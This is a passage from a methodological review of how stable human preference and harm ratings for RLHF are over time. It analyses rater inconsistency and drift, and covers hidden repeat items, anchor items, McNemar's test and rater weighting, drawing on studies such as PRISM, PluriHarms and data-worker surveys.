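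By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The two figures may come from different sets of pairs, since an appendix reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold.

Both rates have a more basic problem. The search matched prompts but not responses, and a person should give two responses different scores if one is better. The next steps in the analysis show how often this happened among the 136 pairs.

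| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses as well | 65 |
| Same AI model as well | 44 |

At least 70 of the 136 "inconsistent" pairs therefore involved different responses to the same prompt. The larger set probably includes many more such pairs, since PRISM's participants rated several models' responses to their opening prompts.

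The 44 remaining cases are much better evidence of instability. Their scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person gave a correct factual explanation 89 points and then 15. Another asked for a story about chicken and dumplings, got advice about writing a cookbook, and scored it 100 one time and 50 the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the researchers considered the type of content when they classified each case.

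The 57% figure can't be used to estimate how many RLHF labels in general are non-attitudes, because the researchers chose these 44 cases for their changed scores, a limitation they acknowledge. The 44 unstable cases would be most of the identical repeats if there were 60 in total, but only about 2% if there were 2,000.

Some of the 44 might not be repeats over time. In later turns of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two responses from the same model, and these could have been identical. Participants might then have scored them differently because they thought they were expected to pick a favorite. That would still be a measurement problem, but it wouldn't show that a preference had changed between occasions.

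### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave them seven pairs of prompts and 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. In 240 of those cases (36%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

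But the researchers judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to score higher. For example, a question about which personal details a school records seems more invasive than one about how it records grades. At least 137 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies came from these four pairs, and in 106 of those, the person's scores followed the expected order.

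The three equivalent pairs provide a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

| Subject of both prompts | Average scores | Cases more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24.2% |

One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The pair's average scores also differ by 15 points, so the wording moved raters mostly in one direction. The higher-scoring prompt mentioned "ignoring alarms", and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters may have responded to the more alarming words, or they may have thought the requests were different. The low rate for the Goldman Sachs pair is less informative than it looks, because its scores were near the bottom of the scale and had little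 room to move.

### What happened after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how harm ratings would change if a team removed inconsistent raters, using a different measure of inconsistency. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculated how much the rater's scores varied within that theme and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied as much within the theme as in a random group.

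The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper reports that filtering out raters with high ratios reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency isn't just noise.

This conclusion depends on a measure of how consistently a rater scores different prompts within a theme, not how consistently they score the same prompt twice. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a request for help with prevention to a request for methods. A rater who scores all five at 90 looks consistent, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent, even though the second rater may be paying more attention to the differences between prompts. Removing the second rater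 would raise the average harm score without necessarily removing any noise.

Random answers on a bounded scale could also create some of the gap. If a rater thinks a prompt deserves a 90 but answers at random one time in five, the average score will be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. Random answers would likewise raise the average for a prompt that deserves a 10 to 18. In a dataset with mostly harmful prompts, careless raters would therefore look permissive without having permissive views. This probably explains only part of the 13-point gap, though. The 14 prompts in the seven pairs averaged about 55. If the rest of the dataset is similar, random answers would lower the average by only a few points.

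In simulations that drew five raters at a time, the majority changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Removing half the raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, most of a random 50 will disagree about 27% of the time. The paper doesn't compare its filter with random removal, so the 18.6% figure doesn't show how much of the change came from removing inconsistent raters in particular.

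### A study with steadier ratings

Ratings don't always change much when people repeat them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale. They rated overall similarity on one day and similarity of meaning and form on the next. Each day, each person saw three pairs twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time and at least 12 other items in between.

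| Question | Same score on repeat | Largest change | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 1 point | 0.37 |
| Similar meaning | 19 of 24 | 1 point | 0.33 |
| Similar form | 18 of 24 | 1 point | 0.61 |

Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference or harm. The researchers also defined every point on the scale and gave worked examples. But the repeats came within a single session, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. The 24 repeats are also too few to rule out larger changes, which could happen up to about 12% of the time.

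The difference in scales also exaggerates the contrast with Ghafouri and colleagues. A one-point change on a five-point scale is a quarter of the range, which is proportionally larger than the 15-point change that counted as inconsistent in PRISM.

Scores from different raters differed more than scores from the same rater on two occasions. For meaning, different raters' scores were within one point 81.5% of the time, while the same person's scores were within one point in all 24 repeats. Much of the disagreement in this study apparently came from lasting differences in how people judged similarity, which the low inter-rater agreement alone would not have shown.

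### How to place hidden repeats

A team can get similar evidence by mixing unmarked repeats into ordinary rating work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and preferably in a different session. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. For research that needs stronger evidence, they suggest repeating 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks.

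A longer gap between the two ratings reduces the effect of memory, but it also gives raters' standards more time to change. Very memorable prompts make poor repeats at any interval. Apart from excluding these, the team should choose repeats at random within each type of task, because a set of easy pairs would make raters look more stable than they are on the real work.

The team should also reverse the order of the responses in half the repeats, so that a rater who always picks the response on the left doesn't look perfectly consistent.

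It helps to have a second rater judge the same repeated pairs. Inter-rater and test–retest agreement are then measured on equally difficult material, which makes the formula for opposite preferences more trustworthy.

The number of repeats a team needs depends on whether it wants to assess the whole project or individual raters. The table gives the margin of error, assuming that true test–retest agreement is 68% and the repeats are independent.

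| Repeats | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 500 | 4 points |

Fifty raters with ten repeats each would therefore give a fairly precise rate for the project but a very imprecise one for any individual rater. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find only the most erratic raters. Suppose a team investigates anyone who gives the same answer on fewer than 16 of 20 repeats. The team would wrongly flag about 4% of raters whose true rate is 90% and miss about 24% of those whose true rate is 70%. With 100 repeats and a cutoff of 80, both error rates would be below 2%.

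### Whether to drop unstable raters

Before dropping inconsistent raters, a team should check whether the items are causing the inconsistency. In PluriHarms, the theme accounted for about half of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and the rater for only about a tenth. Raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so the team couldn't have avoided the problem by recruiting different types of people. If many raters change their answers about the same pairs, a clearer question will probably help more than new raters.

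Unstable labels can still contain useful information. In OpenAI's summary project, leaving out raters with low agreement didn't improve the reward model. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than omitting them.

Down-weighting keeps this information. If several raters with the same underlying preferences judge one pair, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the rater follows their preference:

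weight = log((1 − p) / p)

Here p is the chance of departing from the preference, which the team can estimate from test–retest agreement.

| Test–retest agreement | p | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 52% | 0.40 | 0.4 |

One rater with 90% agreement would slightly outweigh two raters with 68%. But a weight based on 20 repeats could be badly wrong, so the team should move each rater's estimate toward the average. For example, it could add 40 imaginary repeats at the project's average of 68%. A rater who gave the same answer on 17 of 20 real repeats would then get an estimate of (17 + 27.2) / 60 = 74% instead of 85%.

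*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models predict people's preferences. Ten participants chose what they would want a robot to do in 1,800 situations, 20 of which appeared a second time as hidden repeats. The overall score gave more weight to predictions about participants who more often gave the same answer both times.

Weighting raters by the stability of their answers makes sense if unstable answers are errors, but it also makes the result less representative of people with unsettled preferences. In a survey of what the public wants, many people's uncertainty is part of the answer. Weighting by stability would also give extra influence to raters with a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

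A team that drops or down-weights raters should compare the result with removing the same number at random. If harm scores rise much more under the stability filter than under random removal, as they might in PluriHarms, the filter is changing the standard of judgment as well as the amount of noise. The team then has to decide whether it wants the stricter standard.

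## Why ratings change during a labeling project

Rater drift is a directional change in how raters judge the same material. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of responses a second time and change their answers on 20. If ten changes favor the longer response and ten the shorter one, the raters are probably just unsure. If all 20 favor the shorter one, their standard has shifted toward shorter responses.

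A project's average ratings can also change when each rater's standards stay the same, because new raters have joined or the responses are different. The table lists six causes of change and the evidence each tends to leave.

| Cause | Typical trace |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls within a session and recovers after a break |
| Learning | Raters speed up and their labels settle, with most of the change early on |
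| Changed instructions | Many raters' labels shift at once, on the date of the change |
| Staff turnover | The project's average moves, but each rater's own standard stays the same |
| Changed mix of items | Ratings of new items change, but ratings of repeated items usually don't |
| Strain | Ratings of distressing material shift over weeks, in the same direction for raters who share working conditions |

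Much of the evidence about these causes comes from people who labeled images, tweets and other texts rather than comparing chatbot responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items and timing data researchers would need to look for drift.

### Fatigue

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* that workers who had completed at least 100 tasks were about as accurate at the end of their time on a task as at the start. They analyzed about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had expected people who repeat the same task for months to get careless.

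| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy was measured against other workers' votes, so a drift that everyone shared could have gone unnoticed. But when new workers voted on 15,000 of the items six months later, 99.3% of the majority verdicts stayed the same.

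The workers could stop whenever they liked, though. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 people, those whose work fell below a strict acceptance standard tended to leave instead of improving. Tired workers may also have quit before reaching 100 tasks, which would make those who remained look steadier. A contractor who depends on the job can't leave so easily. Whether a caption fits a photo is also much clearer than which of two pieces of advice is better.

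The average across labelers can stay steady while a few of them change a lot. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined 2,571 crowd workers who each labeled 200 small images in sequence. The workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, and only 18 of them lost more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain these drops.

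Nine of the 18 labelers passed the attention checks. One of the nine fell to about 15% accuracy around the 100th to 120th image, then recovered completely. Ten checks were spread over the 200 images, so a lapse of that length would include only about one.

Raters may tire more on more demanding tasks. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Comparing two long technical answers is probably closer in difficulty to reading a mammogram than to recognizing a picture of a frog.

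### Three raters and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of a project in which agreement fell. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practiced on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked separately through seven batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label.

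The study uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 20%. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, so the rate at which two raters agreed on a tweet fell from about 94% to 68%. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is "excellent" by a common rule of thumb, so a team that calculated only the overall figure would have missed the decline.

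Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software identified its language as Setswana. This is evidence against the idea that later tweets were harder to label, but neither measure would detect a batch with more irony.

The raters sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but this doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They sped up most between the first two batches, when their agreement (kappa) was stable, and they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

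Raters also gave the same label several times in a row more often. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three raters. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of working on autopilot. However, runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If tweets arrive in random order, the expected average run is

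1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is each label's share of the total. With 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, roughly the shares in the final dataset, the average run is 1.6. With 10%, 30% and 60%, it is 1.9. A batch with more neutral tweets could therefore produce longer runs from a fully attentive rater. A team that monitors runs should compare them with this expected length.

The time between raters' labels had the strongest relationship with agreement.

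| Time between the first and last rater's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all raters finish a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours. But these figures don't prove that delay causes disagreement, because the average delay grew as the project went on, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Anything else that got worse over time, such as tiredness or end-of-term deadlines, would also make tweets with long delays show more disagreement. Comparing short and long delays within the same batch would help to separate these explanations.

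The kappa of 0.98 is also suspicious. All three raters labeled the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, which is very unlikely unless they were working at the same time. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. Agreement was already down to 0.80 for gaps of 1 to 60 minutes between labels, and was no lower for gaps of up to a day. If the raters' standards had slowly drifted apart, it should have fallen gradually as the gap grew.

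Part of the decline may therefore have occurred because raters stopped working together. Suppose raters labeled two-thirds of a batch's tweets within a minute of one another and the rest within a day. The batch's kappa would be 0.98 × 2/3 + 0.80 × 1/3 = 0.92, the same as in the first batch. Leaving out the 901 tweets lowers the whole project's kappa from 0.76 to 0.68. If raters agreed so often because they worked together, requiring them to label at the same time would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate.

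### Learning on the job

Ratings may also change because raters get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues about pressure on teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

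The total number of technique labels fell only from 1,821 to 1,816 between the two rounds, but on average, only 65% of a technique's original labels reappeared. A team that tracked only the total would have missed this change. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, first round | 0.383 | 0.290 |
| Between raters, second round | 0.405 | 0.286 |
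| Between a rater's own two rounds | 0.514 | 0.394 |

The experts agreed slightly more in the second round, but the non-experts didn't. Across all 25 people, the change in agreement was not statistically significant. The experts also noticed more the second time, listing 3.3 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.3, while the non-experts stayed at about 2.5.

Raters became more certain of their answers and worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. Yet they found the work more demanding and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters had become more aware of their mistakes. They may also have been tired after four weeks.

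To test whether the labels had improved, the researchers gave an AI model 30 labeled dialogues as examples and had it label the dialogues from the middle of the project. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its overlap with the human labels was 0.521 when the examples came from the first round and 0.536 when they came from the second.

This is weak evidence of greater accuracy. After the first round, the raters attended a session that answered their questions about the task, and then they labeled both the test dialogues and the second-round examples. If they had settled on a new standard, even a worse one, the second-round labels would still match the test labels better. The study had no independent answer key to show which standard was right.

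### The same texts four months later

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, tested a longer interval. Three people scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. The correlation between these two raters' scores on the 250 texts rose from at most 0.24 (the paper gives two different figures) to 0.68. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42.

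The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one person's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Such extreme disagreements often include a one-time error that is unlikely to happen again, so the later ratings don't establish that the two raters had developed a shared and better standard.

Dice show the same effect. Suppose two people each roll a die many times, and we keep only the rolls on which they differ by at least four. The average difference on those rolls is 4.3, but if they roll again, it will be about 1.9, although nothing about the dice has changed. The two raters' original scores correlated at 0.63 across all 1,000 texts, so the 0.68 could mean that the raters had returned to their usual level of agreement.

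The researchers also included 30 texts on which the three raters had originally agreed closely or differed only moderately. Most of the scores for these texts changed by no more than 25 points, which is still a quarter of the scale.

In an interview, one rater suggested that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text lower. This would change ratings without a lasting change in the rater's standard. If texts appear in random order, the effect mostly adds noise, but it can bias the ratings if the mix of texts changes during the project.

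### When one kind of response becomes rare

RLHF is meant to make bad responses rarer. As the policy improves, raters see fewer of them and may start to call responses bad that they used to accept. Levari and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in 2018. People judged whether dots were blue or purple, and when blue dots became rare, they began to call some purplish dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals unethical.

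Here is what the effect could do to harm ratings, with invented numbers for 1,000 responses:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful responses | 100 | 20 |
| Mildly problematic responses | 100 | 100 |
| What raters call harmful | Serious cases only | Serious and mild cases |
| Responses flagged | 100 | 120 |

Serious harm has fallen by 80%, but the number of flags has gone up. Showing raters earlier items again would reveal that their standard has changed, because they would now flag mild cases they had passed before.

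Rarity can also have the opposite effect. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people typically become more reluctant to report something when it is rare, and immediate feedback on their answers can affect which way they shift. The direction may also depend on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not*, novices were more inclined to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more inclined to do so when they were common. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

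*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results, found that people's standards shifted more when prevalence differed more, and that feedback increased the shift. *How one block of trials influences the next* found that, when people judged images of skin lesions, the effects could last after prevalence changed again.

A team therefore can't assume that raters will widen a category as its examples become rare. Raters may be more likely to widen it if they seldom learn whether a particular label was right, but these experiments didn't test judgments of chatbot responses.

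Agreement can also fall without any drift if the mix shifts toward pairs that are harder to compare. This may happen as policies improve and produce pairs that are closer in quality. If raters agree on 80% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, agreement falls from 75% to 65% when the share of easy pairs drops from three-quarters to one-quarter.

### New instructions and new raters

A sudden change in labels between batches is easier to date than gradual drift, but its cause can still be unclear. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used two people's judgments of which wording in research papers was annoying. One rater called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The rater labeled the batches on different days, and the researchers had analyzed the first before the second began, so knowing the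 early results could have influenced the later labels. Hidden repeats didn't settle the cause, since the rater gave the same label on 67 of 80 and changed to "annoying" only twice and never away from it.

In commercial projects, the instructions often change. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. One AI fact checker said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession. The Project Lily reviewer had a similar complaint about shifting rules. Only 14% of those surveyed said the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear.

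Some rule changes affect which raters judge which material. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google encouraged raters to skip specialized material they lacked the expertise to judge until late 2024, when it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Such a change could make ratings of medical answers less sensitive to medical errors, even if each rater's standards stayed the same.

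The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent dissatisfied workers. Its percentages are therefore less reliable than its evidence that particular practices exist.

Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, so a long project may replace many of its raters. Suppose five of a project's ten raters are 95% accurate and five are 75% accurate. If three of the weaker ones leave, average accuracy rises from 85% to 89% even though no one has improved. Something similar could have happened in Hata and colleagues' experiment, where the less accurate workers tended to drop out. If every label has a rater ID, a team can check whether individual raters changed how they rate or only the mix of raters changed.

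### Time limits and strain

Many data workers have a target time for each task. In the union survey, more than half of the workers with such targets said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length task, grade it and write feedback. A rater with so little time may have to rely on what is visible at a glance, such as length or layout.

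More than 60% of respondents said that they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limits. If those tasks are mostly long or difficult, the remaining labels will come from easier items, and agreement may rise for that reason alone.

Workers also describe emotional strain. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quotes a worker who called colleagues "scared, stressed, underpaid" and said the culture of fear was bad for quality. In the union survey, 62% said their employer provided no mental health support. A worker at the contractor Telus described seeing videos of people dying and said the job had taken "a huge toll on my mental health". These accounts are evidence of working conditions, but they don't show whether those conditions affected the labels.

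Such conditions matter for the rater-state hypothesis, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal that strained raters come to favor emotionally validating responses. For example, they might prefer immediate, unconditional comfort to a response that moves more quickly to practical help. The strain could come from the preference work itself, when prompts concern abuse or self-harm, or from content moderation work for the same employer.

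A company with the right records could test this hypothesis. If it is correct, raters' preference for comforting responses should grow with the amount of distressing material they have seen. The change should be largest on prompts about distress, and it should be similar among raters who share working conditions. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if preferences stay stable over time once researchers account for the topic, the model version and the instructions.

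The proposal so far has no data on preference raters, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk outline would check whether their measures of comforting language work on the outputs of public AI models. Even a clear result would not show that strained raters caused the comforting language, since a company might have wanted a warmer chatbot.

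### When raters' errors are correlated

When raters share working conditions, a simple formula shows how much information their correlated errors cost. If n raters each label the same pair and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their labels carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 labels and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of labels is 100 / 5.95, or about 17. On an evenly split pair, the 95% margin of error is 24 percentage points, compared with 10 if the labels were independent. Adding more raters from the same group hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Spreading the 100 labels across twenty separate groups of five raters would provide the equivalent of 83 independent labels, if errors in one group are unrelated to errors in another.

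Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that this loss of information is separate from bias. If strain shifts an even split to 53–47, the expected result is 53–47 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.2, but the higher correlation makes the shift harder to detect. A 3-point margin of error requires about 1,000 independent labels, but a single group with a correlation of 0.05 can provide the equivalent of at most 20, however many people it employs.

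Raters who rely on the same AI model can also make correlated errors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote Andrew Lauzon, who rated AI outputs for the Google contractor GlobalLogic, as saying that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's AI model, instead of doing independent research.

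## Telling rater drift from real change in preferences

A company asks raters whether its chatbot's responses are harmful. They say yes to 30% of the responses in January and 18% in June. Fatigue, strain or new instructions may have made the raters more lenient, the chatbot may have improved, or the public may have changed its mind about what counts as harm. If the public has changed its mind, the labels reflect something the company wants to know. Only a change in the raters' own standards is an error to correct.

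### Crossing raters with responses

To find out whether raters have become more lenient or the responses have improved, the company can have experienced and newly hired raters judge a mix of responses from January and June. The table shows the share of responses that each group calls harmful, using invented numbers.

| Raters | January's responses | June's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters, in January | 30% | |
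| Experienced raters, in June | 24% | 18% |
| New raters, in June | 30% | 24% |

In June, both groups label the newer responses harmful less often than the older ones, by 6 percentage points, so the chatbot has improved. On the same responses, the experienced raters choose that label 6 points less often than the new raters do, and 6 points less often than they themselves did in January. Half of the drop from 30% to 18% therefore comes from improvement in the chatbot and half from rater drift.

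The two effects don't always add up exactly. If the experienced raters had called only 12% of June's responses harmful, that would mean they had become especially lenient about the newer responses, perhaps because they had grown used to the chatbot's current style. The comparison also depends on hiring and training the new raters the same way as the old ones.

If raters see only new responses, a change in their ratings could come from the responses or from the raters. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, in weekly batches. Each round of training changed the model's responses, and a reward model can become inaccurate on responses unlike those it learned from. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from the latest version before training it further. With this schedule, if raters found more pairs too close to call, the responses might have become more alike or the raters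 less careful. Repeating some pairs from the first week in every later batch would help to tell which.

### Evidence from outside the project

Now suppose the new raters also call only 24% of January's responses harmful. Everyone judging in June is then more lenient than the raters were in January. The public's views may have changed, but new instructions or a different hiring process could have had the same effect. The company can't identify the cause by collecting more labels from its own raters.

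Telling rater drift from a real change in preferences requires judgments from people who have never worked on the project. Suppose the share of raters giving a particular answer falls from 30% to 24% between two months. The project could ask a random sample of the public the same question about the same responses in both months. If the public's share also falls by 6 points, the raters have probably followed a real change. If it stays the same, they have probably drifted. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of that size, the survey would need about 900 independent judgments each month, and it would have to begin before the change.

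The timing and subject of a shift are weaker clues. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information, social influence and changes in who is asked as possible causes of shifting preferences. A change that follows a news event and affects only one topic is more likely to come from the news than from tiredness, although raters could react to the event more strongly than the public does.

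A real change in public opinion should affect the labels only if the labels are meant to estimate what the public wants. Raters hired to apply company policy should keep applying it until the company changes it.

### Anchor items and McNemar's test

An anchor item is one that a team keeps unchanged and has raters judge again at intervals. A basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw items at random from each type of task, without looking at their labels.
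2. Save the exact text, question, instructions and layout, with the date and an anonymous rater ID.
3. Mix the items unmarked into ordinary work, and have the same raters judge them again.
4. Count the changes in each direction.

Here is an example with 200 items.

| | Second label: harmful | Second label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label: harmful | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| First label: acceptable | 16 | 104 | 120 |
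| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Raters changed 52 of the 200 labels, and this 26% rate measures how unstable their judgments are. They changed 36 labels from "harmful" to "acceptable" and 16 the other way, so most of the changes cancel out. The net movement of 20 labels toward "acceptable" measures the drift, and it lowers the share of harmful labels from 40% to 30%.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. It uses only the labels that changed. If the raters' standard had stayed the same, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

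(36 − 16)² / (36 + 16) = 400 / 52 = 7.7

Chance would produce a value this large only about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006), or 0.8% by an exact calculation with coin tosses. The size of the drift is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

The coin-toss logic fails if the team chooses anchors by their first labels. If it repeats only responses that raters first called harmful, every change must be to "acceptable", and ordinary carelessness will look like drift.

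The test also assumes that the changes are independent. Suppose ten raters each judged 20 of the anchors, and any two changes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the net count is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large as the test assumes. Dividing 7.7 by 1.95 gives 3.9, and p rises to about 0.05. The team should also count the changes for each rater, since one person could have made most of them.

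Opposite shifts on different topics can cancel out. If 20 political items move toward "acceptable" and 6 move away from it, while 6 medical items move toward "acceptable" and 20 move away, the net shift is zero. Tested separately, each topic gives a statistic of 7.5, which is strong evidence of drift.

If a quarter of the labels change, 200 anchors give a team about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, and about 800 give the same chance of detecting a 5-point shift. For pairwise comparisons, the team has to choose a direction to test, such as whether more changes favor the shorter response or the longer one.

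### When hidden repeats miss a change

Repeated items can reveal drift only over the period between their two showings. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of annoying wording in research papers, repeated each item within its own batch, so the hidden repeats couldn't explain why one rater's share of "annoying" labels rose by 4.4 percentage points between batches. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. To investigate the rise, the researchers would have needed to include items from the first batch in the second.

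The study would also have needed more repeated items. The rater changed only two repeated labels to "annoying" and none away from it, and an exact test on two changes can't give a p-value below 0.5. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six changes, all in the same direction. If the rater's standard had moved enough to raise the share of "annoying" labels by 4.4 percentage points, and no labels moved back, about 140 repeated items would produce six changes on average.

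The other rater's results also show the need to repeat items across sessions. This rater gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats, and about as many labels changed to "annoying" (three) as from it (four). The rater called 11.5% and 11.6% of recent items annoying in the two batches, then 17.9% in a later set. The researchers suspect that the work had made the rater more sensitive to the wording, but the later set contained different sentences, which may have been more annoying.

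### What invariance over time requires

Labels are comparable over time only if a response of a given quality is as likely to get each label in June as in January. A team can check this by comparing different kinds of anchor responses. In this invented example, the percentages are the shares of raters who call each kind of response harmful.

| Anchor responses | January | June | Change | Shift in log odds |
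|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly harmful | 20% | 12% | −8 points | −0.6 |
| Moderately harmful | 50% | 35% | −15 points | −0.6 |
| Seriously harmful | 90% | 83% | −7 points | −0.6 |

In percentage points, ratings of the moderate responses seem to have changed about twice as much as ratings of the mild and serious ones. In log odds, all three shifted by 0.6, as they would if raters had only become more lenient. The team can correct for this by adjusting all the ratings by the same amount in log odds. If only ratings of the mild responses had shifted, raters would have changed their view of mild harm, and applying one correction to everything would distort the labels of serious cases.

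Anchors can also go out of date. A response that correctly names a country's prime minister in January may be wrong in June. Raters who notice this should change their labels, so the team should remove anchors whose right answer depends on the date.

### Models in which severity changes

The ordinary many-facet Rasch model gives each rater one fixed severity. The simplest extension adds a term for each period, which captures the average change but doesn't show which raters changed. Other versions estimate each rater's severity separately in every period, so they don't use a rater's severity in one period to help estimate it in the next.

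Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links the periods:

severity in period t ~ Normal(severity in period t − 1, σ)

This means a rater's severity usually stays near its previous value, and σ is the typical size of the change. Each rater has a separate σ, which measures how much that rater drifts.

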